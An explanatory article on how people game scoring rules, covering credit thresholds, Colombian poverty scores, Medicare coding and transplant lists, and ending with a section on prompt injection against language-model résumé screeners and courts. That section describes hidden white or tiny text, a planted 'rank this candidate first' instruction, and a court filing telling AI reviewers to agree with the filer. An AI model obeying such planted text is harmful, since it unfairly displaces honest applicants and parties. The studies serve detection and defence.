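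The bank again starts with a threshold of 600 and finds 51 borrowers with a reported score of exactly 600, only one of whom is qualified. It raises the threshold to 601. Applicants with true scores from 551 to 600 now raise their reported scores to 601. The bank finds 51 borrowers at that score, two of whom are qualified, and raises the threshold again.

The process stops at 625. Of the 51 borrowers who report exactly 625, 26 are qualified, so the bank is right slightly more often than wrong when it approves them. It still lends to 25 unqualified people, and refitting won't change that, because 625 is already one of the best thresholds for the data it produces. Such a rule is *performatively stable*. The bank would make no mistakes with a threshold of 650, but it never reaches that threshold if it only fits the latest data. To find it, the bank would have to predict how people would respond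 to a threshold it had not yet tried.

In this example the answer takes a little arithmetic. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a family of costs they call *separable*, where the cost of a change is roughly a number assigned to the new state minus a number assigned to the old one. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the best rule overall as computationally intractable, and defines a weaker goal, a local optimum.

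Couto and colleagues found that retraining as often as possible can backfire on a bank. In their model, many lenders and many applicants adapt to one another, and strategies that earn more than average spread. Moderate lenders accept fakers, while strict lenders refuse both fakers and qualified applicants who have not paid to raise their scores.

When 85% of applicants are qualified and a bad loan loses 2.5 times what a good loan earns, the model can settle in either of two states. In the first, every lender is strict, and qualified applicants must make an effort to meet the standard. In the second, every lender is moderate, and qualified applicants need no extra effort. Unqualified applicants fake their qualifications in both states, but this gets them loans only in the second. When lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to the state in which faking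 works. When lenders adapted five times faster, 52% did.

The model's equations suggest that this happens because a strict lender loses the qualified customers who have not yet learned to clear its threshold. Lenders that react quickly relax their standards to win those customers back. Once fewer than 10% of lenders are strict, qualified applicants no longer find it worthwhile to meet the strict threshold, so a strict lender would turn away most of them.

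The percentages depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, and the direction of the effect is not settled either. Zrnic and colleagues (2021) found that faster updating by a single decision-maker lowers the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that competition between lenders may explain the difference.

### What a strategy-aware rule takes for granted

Raising the threshold to 650 is the simplest way to allow for gaming in advance. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, extend the idea to rules with many inputs. For each candidate rule, their method replaces every past applicant's data with the data the applicant would have submitted under that rule. It then looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the altered data. They noted that such methods were not widely used at the time, partly because most of the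 research was theoretical.

Any rule of this kind depends on a forecast of what people will do. The usual forecast assumes that the deployer knows how much money or effort gaming takes, that this amount stays the same and that people respond rationally. The threshold also cannot be raised above the highest possible score. If that score were 640, the bank could not set a threshold of 650, and a threshold of 640 would let in the ten unqualified applicants from 590 to 599.

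The deployer can cope with some uncertainty about costs. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using only a rough estimate of what changing a message would cost spammers. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. Levanon and Rosenfeld propose choosing the rule whose worst result across a range of plausible costs is the least bad. If the bank knew only that a point costs between 0.02 and 0.04, this approach would give a threshold of about 637 and at most 13 mistakes.

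In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), Dong, Roth and colleagues study a deployer that never observes people's true data or how hard it is for them to game the rule, which may differ from person to person. The deployer adjusts its rule after each case, and over time does nearly as well as the best fixed rule would have done. The paper also assumes that only unqualified people game the rule, because a spam filter, for example, should not require honest senders to disguise their mail. But the deployer has to learn after each decision whether it was correct, and a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

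A rule can also change the cost of adapting to it. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, as did its price, and families spent more on essay coaching and other activities. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, designed a rule that accounts for how this year's criteria will affect next year's costs. They tested it on 100 simulated applicants in each of two years, using real admissions statistics for the simulation.

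A rule that ignored its effect on the next year's gaming costs made an average of 49.7 mistakes over the two years, and the researchers' rule made 34.2. Their rule did slightly worse in the first year and much better in the second, when gaming cost more. Gaming by unqualified applicants fell from 41.1 cases to 15.7, but gaming by qualified applicants rose from 11.0 to 23.7. As with the threshold of 650, some of the gain in accuracy came from burdening people who deserved a place. The size of the gain also depends on how strongly one year's rule affects the next year's costs, which the researchers chose.

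*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from psychology that people feel losses more keenly than gains, misjudge probabilities and measure themselves against a rough personal standard. A rule that assumes applicants are rational can therefore fail in two ways. In *over-defence*, it guards against gaming that never happens and rejects qualified people who did not alter their data. In *under-defence*, people alter their data more than is worthwhile and get past the rule.

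By default, Lv and colleagues give a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain. If the applicants in the bank example weighted the cost of climbing this way, each point would seem to cost 0.045 and nobody would climb more than 22 points. The threshold of 650 would then exclude 28 qualified applicants, those with scores from 600 to 627.

On a set of credit records, a rule built for rational applicants was right 76.1% of the time when the simulated applicants were rational and 69.5% of the time when they were biased. A rule that allowed for bias was right 82.4% of the time with the biased applicants. These results are weak evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers simulated the applicants' behaviour with the kinds of bias that their method assumes. Allowing for biases that people do not have can also make a rule less accurate. On another dataset, when the applicants were rational,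 the rule that allowed for bias was right 75.3% of the time and the ordinary one 78.5%.

### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Gaming pays in the bank example because a single point can turn a certain refusal into a certain approval. The bank could remove that jump by using a lottery. Suppose that it refuses everyone up to 575 and approves everyone from 625, and that in between the chance of approval rises by two percentage points for each point of score. One more point then brings an extra 0.02 of a loan on average and costs 0.02, so climbing gains nothing. (To be safe, the bank would make the slope slightly gentler.)

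The table compares the rules for the original 200 applicants. The figures for the lottery are averages.

| Rule | Unqualified applicants approved | Qualified applicants refused | Cost to qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 600 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 625, where retraining stops | 25 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Threshold of 650 | 0 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Lottery between 575 and 625 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 |

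Braverman and Garg's measure of efficiency counts a mistake as much as a cost of 1 to a qualified applicant. By that measure, the lottery is the best of the four. Its mistakes and costs add up to 12.5, compared with 25.5 for the threshold of 650. Braverman and Garg prove that for a broad class of costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to alter their data. Such a rule usually involves some randomness.

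A lottery can also improve accuracy when a higher threshold is impossible. In one of their examples, applicants are split evenly between two possible scores, and moving from the lower to the higher takes effort equal to half the value of being accepted. Any fixed rule is right half the time, because everyone ends up with the same decision. A rule that always accepts the higher score and accepts the lower one half the time is right in 75% of cases.

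But the bank would struggle to keep its promise. Once nobody games the rule, the reported scores are true, and the bank could do better by quietly approving everyone above 600 and refusing the rest. Applicants who expected this would start gaming their scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness. The law may also require a lender to treat identical applicants identically, and a qualified applicant with a score of 600 might reasonably object to a coin toss.

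Competition weakens a lottery further. An unqualified applicant with a score of 585 has a 20% chance of approval at one bank. If five banks run separate lotteries with the same odds and the applicant applies to all of them, the chance of at least one approval is 67%.

Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the data instead, for example by limiting what the deployer may see. This is easier to enforce than a promise to ignore information the deployer already has. In some of their examples, the noise makes decisions more accurate overall and equally accurate for two groups that differ in how easily they can adapt to the rule. Their results cover rules with a single input.

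### Inputs that are harder to fake

If gaming the score cost 0.10 per point instead of 0.02, no applicant would raise their score by more than 10 points. The bank could then set its threshold at 610, and the ten qualified applicants below it would spend 5.5 in total to reach it. Making inputs harder to fake therefore helps the deployer and most of the qualified applicants, while raising the threshold helps only the deployer.

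Sometimes the deployer can directly affect how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures. Levanon and Rosenfeld give the example of a bank that considers how many credit cards an applicant has and also issues cards. By changing its fees and its conditions for getting a card, the bank can make it easier or harder for applicants to change that number.

But how hard it is to game a rule also depends on what other people do. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) points out that books would no longer be cheap if every parent bought them for the attic. A few students who falsely claim to be top of their class may go unnoticed, while a large number would prompt the university to investigate. In such cases, widespread gaming partly deters further gaming, and a deployer that assumes applicants act independently will misjudge how many will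 try it. A popular trick can also become easier to use, as happened when businesses began to sell places on other people's credit cards.

An input that is hard to fake may also be hard for honest applicants to provide. If the bank required five years of audited accounts, few people would fake them, but many reliable borrowers with informal work would have none to submit.

### Checking the data

The deployer can also check what people submit. When Couto and colleagues let the moderate lenders in their model recognise every fake, 96% of starting points instead led to a state in which unqualified applicants improved and qualified ones faced no extra burden.

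Couto and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection is a strong assumption, but with their payoffs, a much lower detection rate would be enough to make improving the better choice. Approval is worth 50 to an applicant, improving costs 5 and faking costs 1. If a lender catches a fake with probability *q*, faking brings 50(1 − *q*) − 1 on average, while improving brings a certain 45. Improving is therefore better once *q* is above 8%. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of improving. If improving cost 40, the lender would have to catch more than 78% of fakes. People who cannot improve at all will still fake whenever their chance of escaping detection is high enough.

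Telling people how to improve also helps. In another version of the model, strict lenders tell refused applicants what would qualify them, and accept those who do it. Starting from an even mix, every unqualified applicant ends up improving. However, about 65% of lenders remain strict, so qualified applicants still have to make an effort to meet the stricter standard. This version also relies on strict lenders to catch anyone who fakes the recommended improvement.

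Another limit of checks is that they catch only false data. An inspector who visited the house would find the books in the attic, and a credit bureau would confirm that the borrowed card history is on the applicant's file. To close these loopholes, the deployer has to use a different input or find out how the applicant obtained the current one.

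## Gaming of benefit scores, health payments and transplant lists

When a formula allocates public money or scarce treatment, an official, insurer or doctor often supplies the data and may benefit from changing them. This differs from the usual model of strategic classification, in which applicants alter their own data.

### A poverty score in Colombia

In the early 1990s the Colombian government decided to concentrate its social spending on the poor. It could not observe long-term poverty directly, so municipalities sent interviewers door to door with a questionnaire. A computer program turned each family's answers about its home, utilities, education and members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, a wider range of benefits.

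In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that an unusual number of families scored just below the eligibility threshold once local officials knew the formula. The data cover about 18 million people in towns and cities, interviewed between 1994 and 2003 (described in an earlier draft, Camacho and Conover, 2010). Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. The number of families had shown no consistent jump at the threshold before then, but one appeared in 1998 and grew over the following years.

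Economists call such a pile-up *bunching*. The score depends on many separate answers, so scores just below 47 shouldn't normally be much more common than scores just above it. Suppose that about 1,000 families would normally fall in each one-point band around the threshold. If the records show 1,300 families in the band just below and 700 in the band just above, someone has probably moved about 300 families from above the threshold to below it. This estimate comes from the distribution as a whole, so it doesn't identify which families were moved.

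The jump is hard to explain without manipulation. If a recession had made families poorer, or the formula favoured certain totals, the same jump should appear in other surveys. But Camacho and Conover found smooth distributions in national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained from a low score. Better targeting of poor families by officials is also an unlikely explanation. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed roughly constant, and better targeting would have produced more low scores in general, not a sharp drop at 47.

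Bunching does not reveal manipulated scores that are far below the threshold. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them had a score of 31. They also had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. Camacho and Conover looked for such cases by searching for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month. They found about 415,000 people, 97% of them below the threshold, compared with half of the people in the 1993 national survey.

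The central government had distributed the scoring program as a safeguard. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. Most of the cheating therefore consisted of false answers, which the program scored correctly. A few municipalities instead entered whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced.

Tens of thousands of repeated answers under one supervisor point to officials, although there are also stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. Election patterns also fit manipulation by officials. Before officials had the formula, when many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, municipalities carried out more interviews around elections. Afterwards, the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested. Mayors could not serve two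 terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another post. The link is modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the closeness of elections associated with a 0.18-standard-deviation increase in the jump.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation Camacho and Conover documented corresponded to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. The manipulation also undermined a common way of measuring a benefit's effects. Economists often compare families just below a threshold with families just above it, assuming that chance separates them, but in Colombia the difference may have been a mayor's favour.

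### Paying people in Kenya to game a rule

The Colombian records reveal manipulation after it has happened, but a deployer that wants to allow for gaming in advance has to know how hard each input is to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in Nairobi by imitating lenders who score applicants on their phone use. The paper cites a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then took $30,000 from the lender in a day.

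The researchers put an app on the phones of 1,557 people and recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, so that the researchers could measure their normal behaviour. In other weeks they received a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents at the time) for each incoming call.

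The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*² cents, where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change. A person paid *b* cents a unit therefore gains *bd* − ½*cd*², which is greatest when *d = b/c*. The estimates of *c* were about 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A payment of 1 cent a unit would therefore lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, make two more calls and receive about one more. The average length of calls hardly responded to payment. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

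In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. The researchers randomly assigned them either a standard rule, fitted to normal behaviour, or one that anticipated gaming, and also randomised whether they saw the rule. Those who saw it got the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every ten calls, and sliders to work out what they would earn (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). Making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so any change in phone use made for the reward was gaming.

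High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard rule for income therefore added 0.625 cents for each call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text. The rule designed to account for gaming reduced the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents, but reduced the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, because people can easily send fewer texts.

The table gives the typical error for all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict, including income and intelligence. The error is the gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. (More exactly, it is the square root of the average squared gap.)

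| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule to participants raised its error by 23%. When participants could see the rule being used, a rule designed to account for gaming had an 11% smaller error than the standard one, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have arisen by chance.

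As in Colombia, knowing the rule helped people game it. When participants knew only what the app was designed to guess, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see the formula.

This is the best evidence so far that a strategy-aware rule can work on real people, but the setting was easy in some respects. The researchers had invited participants to game the rule, and nobody risked a penalty or a debt. The phone data also explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so before any gaming, paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1.5% larger. The model of behaviour ranked the rules well but overstated the error that gaming would cause. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64.

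A deployer that cannot afford such an experiment could ask people to guess the results. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people about how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule built on these guesses did much better than the standard rule for one of the two characteristics tested and about as well for the other.

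### Diagnoses and payments in Medicare Advantage

The Colombian officials needed false answers. An American health insurer can raise its payments with diagnoses that are all true.

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a monthly amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. According to the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC, 2026), which advises Congress, Medicare Advantage has 35.5 million members in 2026, 55% of beneficiaries, and the government paid insurers an estimated $537 billion in 2025.

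If every member brought in the same amount, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The government therefore multiplies a base rate by a *risk score*, which adds up weights for the member's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month, a woman's age and sex count for 0.5, and her diabetes counts for 0.2. Her insurer gets $700 a month. If it also records heart failure, with a weight of 0.3, it gets $1,000 a month. That is $3,600 more a year, whether or not it spends any more on her care. (These weights are invented.)

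The government bases the weights on traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record every diagnosis. For example, a kidney disease might affect 20 of every 100 people. Ten have serious cases, which each add $2,400 a year to the cost of care, and ten have mild cases that add nothing. If doctors in traditional Medicare record only the serious cases, the formula will value the diagnosis at $2,400. An insurer that looks for the disease and records all 20 cases then collects $48,000 for illness that costs it $24,000.

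An inspector would find nothing false in those 20 records. The insurer might even be helping its members, since finding a disease early can prevent worse illness. The overpayment arises because a diagnosis means something different when somebody has gone looking for it.

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), its March report to Congress, projects that the government will spend $76 billion (14%) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026), an account of the commission's January meeting, attributes about $22 billion to *coding intensity*, the more thorough recording of diagnoses. Most of the difference has another cause, although people often quote the full $76 billion as the cost of inflated diagnoses.

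Most of the rest comes from *favourable selection*. Fierce Healthcare's *The feds will overpay Medicare Advantage plans by $76B this year* explains that the people who join tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Two people with the same diagnoses and score can differ in how much care they use, with one seeing doctors constantly and the other hardly ever. If the second is more likely to join, the insurer profits without altering any record. MedPAC acknowledges that it often cannot separate all the causes of selection and coding with the available data, but argues that the government pays too much in either case.

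The insurers' side disputes both the size of the excess and the comparison behind it. The Better Medicare Alliance, an industry-backed advocacy group, issued a memo on the day of the report (Buck 2026, *MedPAC*). The memo cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, that puts the effect of coding at 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC's $22 billion is about 4% of what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. If the two percentages have the same base, the CMS figure would mean $8 billion to $11 billion, which is still a large sum but half of MedPAC's estimate or less.

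In its January reply, the Better Medicare Alliance (2026) also objected that MedPAC compares two very different models of care and leaves out what members gain. Insurers did spend nearly $24 billion in 2023 on services that Medicare does not cover, such as dental care, according to slides from the commission's January meeting, MedPAC (2026). These benefits matter in judging whether the extra money is well spent, but they are not evidence that the risk scores are accurate. An insurer that records more diagnoses also has more to spend on such benefits than a competitor with equally sick members.

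The excess has fallen since 2023. Word & Brown report MedPAC's estimates as 20% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 18% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, compared with 14% this year. The Better Medicare Alliance attributes the fall to new data and V28, a revision of the risk formula that changed which diagnoses count and by how much. If so, the government has made some progress by changing the weights, much as the Kenyan researchers did with text messages, without having to prove that any insurer cheated.

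### The 2018 change to heart transplants

A risk score uses a patient's diagnosis to predict how much care they will need. The American waiting list for donor hearts ranks patients partly by the care they are receiving, which is taken as a sign of how urgently they need a transplant.

In October 2018 the national transplant network replaced its three levels of urgency for adults with six. A patient's level now depended heavily on the equipment keeping them alive. Patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs outside the body, generally went into the first level. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that doctors thread into the main artery, could qualify for the second. Stable patients living at home with a surgically implanted pump usually went into the fourth.

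Doctors quickly changed their treatment. Balloon pumps became several times as common among patients who received transplants, and implanted pumps became less common. A doctor choosing between drugs and a balloon pump could now move a patient up the list by using the pump, even though the patient was no sicker.

The change also has a medical reason. A patient with a balloon pump has to stay in hospital, so the device is a poor way to survive a wait of many months. Once patients in the second level could expect a heart much sooner, a temporary pump became a realistic way to survive until the transplant, and it spared some of them major surgery to implant a permanent one. A doctor who thought only about the patient's health could have made the same switch. But the temporary pump carries its own risks, such as bleeding and damage to blood vessels, and it may be the better treatment only because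 it moves the patient up the list.

The number of pumps therefore shows that doctors responded to the ranking, but not why. The patients' measurements would be better evidence of motive. To qualify for the second level with a balloon pump, a patient generally has to show signs of a failing circulation, such as low blood pressure. If the new pump patients were as ill as those who had received pumps before 2018, need would be the likelier explanation. Gaming would be likelier if their readings bunched just inside the limits, as the Colombian scores did. Fewer deaths on the waiting list would count in favour of the new system as a whole, but would not show that each pump was necessary. Both motives probably played a part, but the change in treatment alone does not show how much each contributed.

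### Who alters the data, and what a change proves

The Kenyan participants had to send or hold back every text themselves, while a Colombian official could change the answers of thousands of families in a day. An insurer can also set up one procedure for finding diagnoses and apply it to all its members. Altering one more record takes these intermediaries almost no extra effort, so a deployer that judges how hard gaming is by what an applicant could do alone will badly underestimate how much to expect. Penalising the beneficiaries would also miss the people responsible. A family in Colombia may not have known that someone had lowered its score, and a Medicare member rarely sees their risk score.

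Unlike mayors and insurers, doctors have a duty to the patient in front of them. When one hospital moves its patient up the list, another patient waits longer, probably at a hospital the doctor has never visited. A doctor who refuses to game the list puts their own patient at a disadvantage if others do it, so even doctors who dislike the practice have a reason to join in.

A change in behaviour can be called gaming with more confidence when there is a comparison without the incentive. In Kenya, researchers created one through random assignment. Household surveys provided a similar comparison in Colombia, though they could not show who had changed the answers. Traditional Medicare is a weaker comparison for Medicare Advantage because people choose which of the two to join. The heart transplant list has no group without the incentive, since the new levels applied to every American transplant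 hospital from the same day.

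## Language models that decide, and the texts written to sway them

A Colombian official who wanted to lower a family's poverty score had to falsify its answers, because nothing written on the questionnaire could change the formula. A bank's score *z = a + bx* is protected in the same way, since the applicant supplies *x* but the bank controls *a* and *b*. An employer or a court that gives documents to a language model loses much of this protection, because a sentence in a document may change how the model judges it.

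### Why a model may obey a document it is supposed to judge

An employer that screens résumés this way usually sends a text called a *prompt* to a general-purpose model rather than training its own. The first part of the prompt contains the employer's instructions, such as a job description and a request for a score out of 100. The second part is the text that a program has extracted from the applicant's résumé file. The model processes the whole prompt as one sequence and generates a continuation, which the employer uses as the score.

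A language model receives both its instructions and the résumé it is judging as text. A bank's program can only multiply the number 8 by a coefficient *b*, but a sentence in a résumé can take the form of an instruction, and developers train language models to follow instructions. Developers also train the models to prioritize text in certain positions or between certain markers, but the models learn this as a tendency and can depart from it.

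CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note for judges from an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts in Brazil, says hidden prompts work because models cannot tell a system's instructions from the data it receives. This is slightly overstated, since models often recognise a planted instruction and ignore it, though nobody can yet guarantee that a given model always will.

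*Prompt injection* means placing text in a document or message to steer a language model that reads it. Barach (2026) observes in *ResumeShield* that résumé screening suits this technique because the applicant supplies the whole document. The injected text must reach the model through text extraction without being noticed by a recruiter who opens the file. Applicants therefore make the text the same color as the page or too small to read, or put it in parts of the file that don't appear on screen. Simple extraction software collects the characters regardless of how they look.

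Planted text can influence a ruling without asking for a favourable verdict. *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, the council that oversees Brazil's courts, warns that an instruction in a filing could make a model leave an argument out of a summary. The summary might still look impartial, so a judge who read nothing else would have no reason to suspect anything.

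### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The largest count of such attempts comes from the records of hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched two collections of résumés from which hireEZ had removed names and contact details. One came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, and the other from the systems in which large employers store applications.

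| Collection | Résumés | Period | Flagged for hidden text | Share of flagged résumés with an explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant matching | 83,277 | July 2024 to November 2025 | 993 (1.19%) | 9.5% |
| Employers' systems | 113,405 | July 2019 to December 2025 | 1,037 (0.91%) | 4.3% |

The researchers built two detectors. The first checks the type for text that is tiny, nearly the same colour as its background or so faint that it leaves almost no mark on the page. A language model then judges whether each excerpt looks like manipulation or an accident of formatting. The second uses a model to compare a picture of every page with the extracted text and identify words that appear only in the extracted text.

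Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés and agreed in flagging 517. The researchers checked 100 of those by hand and confirmed them all. Flags raised by only one detector were much less reliable. Of those checked, 60 of 100 from the first detector were genuine, and 41 of 85 from the second. Some false alarms came from decorative lettering or leftovers from file conversion. In others, the second detector's model wrongly marked plainly visible words as missing. Overall, about 86% of the first detector's flags were correct and 93% of the second's. The researchers used the first for the full count because it could process everything for about $20, compared with $2,680 for the second.

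The researchers call the resulting figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound, but about one flag in seven was wrong, which inflates the count, while missed cases reduce it by an unknown amount. They inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés. That would be some 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors flagged.

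In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, applicants had hidden ordinary professional content rather than explicit instructions. They most often hid lists of skills, and sometimes requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this works better than hiding instructions because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. Hidden skills end up in the right field, but an instruction fits none of them and may be lost.

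Whether a hidden list of skills should count as prompt injection is debatable. It is closer to the gaming that economists modelled long before, because it changes the applicant's data but not the rule. It also works on software that only counts keywords, and the researchers found examples from 2019, before screening with language models became common. Counting only explicit instructions reduces the number of flagged résumés from 2,030 to about 140, or one in 1,400.

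The paper's detailed results are less alarming than its abstract, which reports that prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years". In the employers' systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the applicant-matching data, the share declined from around 1.5% to 1.0% over 17 months, but the number of manipulated résumés still grew because applications increased faster than the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the decline, but they tested neither explanation.

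Nobody knows how many of these applicants got an interview or a job as a result, because the records contained no hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to try injections on live systems. hireEZ, which took part in the study, also has a commercial interest, since it has built both detectors into its products. The team has released the detectors, so outsiders can run them, but they cannot repeat the count because the résumés are confidential.

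### What one added sentence does to a ranking

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment in which two language models ranked ten invented applicants for a job in computer support. The résumés shared a template and differed only in details such as years of experience. The researchers then added one of two sentences to a résumé. The first only praised the candidate, and the second ordered the model to rank the candidate first.

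They tried this in a pool of ten applicants who all had five years of experience, and in another pool of ten where half had five years and half had ten. The table gives the average number of places an applicant gained when no one else in the pool used the sentence.

| Model | Pool | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Equal candidates | 0.6 | 2.4 |
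| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mixed, weaker candidate | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mixed, weaker candidate | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates start in 5.5th place on average, so a sentence that always moved its user to first place would gain them 4.5 places on average. With either sentence, the gain in DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings was close to that. In the mixed pool, a candidate with five years of experience would start around eighth if the model ranked people by experience. A gain of 6.5 places moves that candidate almost to the top, past people with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates could "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. That seems too mild for this case, since the instruction improved the weaker candidate's position in 93% of rounds.

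The sentence helped applicants less as more of them used it. Among ten equal candidates ranked by DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage was close to zero once about eight had added it. Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening is most vulnerable when manipulation is rare.

However, much of this decline follows from the arithmetic of a ranking. If a model obeyed every injection and put all *k* of the ten applicants who used one above everyone else, their average position would be (*k* + 1)/2, compared with 5.5 before, so they would gain an average of (10 − *k*)/2 places. That is 4.5 places for one applicant, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and none if all ten do it. Since a model that obeys every injection would produce much the same decline, the decline is not evidence that the model has become harder to fool.

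Applicants who leave their résumés alone lose the places that the others gain. If five of the ten inject, the other five fall from an average of 5.5th place to eighth. If nine do, the remaining one comes last. With this easily swayed model, injecting places an applicant 4.5 places higher on average than not injecting, however many others do it. Every applicant therefore has a reason to inject, even though nobody gains if they all do. The experiments measured gains against a pool in which nobody injected, and did not examine what happened to the honest applicants.

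A screener that scores each résumé separately and accepts everyone above a threshold would have no such limit, so all ten applicants could get past it at once.

Real screening differs from the experiments in other ways. Baxi and colleagues tested one job, short lists and two models, one of which, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. The sentences they tested added no qualifications, so the results do not cover the hidden skill lists that make up most of the hireEZ cases.

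### Whether models prefer applications that a model wrote

An applicant may gain an advantage from a language model without hiding anything. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, tested whether models favour their own writing. The researchers had several models rewrite the summary at the top of more than 2,000 résumés that people had written before chatbots became widespread. They then asked a model to choose between its own version and the original. The rest of the résumé stayed the same, so the applicant's experience could not explain the choice.

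Models generally preferred their own text, even when the researchers controlled for writing quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Most people would use this loophole innocently, because an applicant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a summary probably does not know which model the employer uses. If many employers bought the same screening product, applicants who used a chatbot built on the same model would have an advantage at all of them.

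Xu, Li and Jiang more than halved the bias with simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore who or what had written the text, or combining its vote with those of other models. The evidence comes from simulations, not employers' records. Later models may also have different biases, so an employer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

### Court filings and scientific papers

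Some of the best-documented attempts at prompt injection come from courts, because a judge who finds one has to explain what happened. On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit about health records, filed a motion with tiny white text at the top and bottom that told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with him. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the file on paper. They describe his ruling of 6 August as apparently the first American decision to punish an injection aimed at a court.

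The injection could not have worked, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge had rejected the motion after reading a printed copy. He still punished the attempt. He compared the hidden text to a private conversation with the judge that the other side cannot hear or answer, according to Mondaq's summary, *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. Elliott had continued to hide messages in later filings, including a greeting, after the court ordered him to explain himself. Berman (2026) quotes that order in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and now has to bring his documents to the court on paper.

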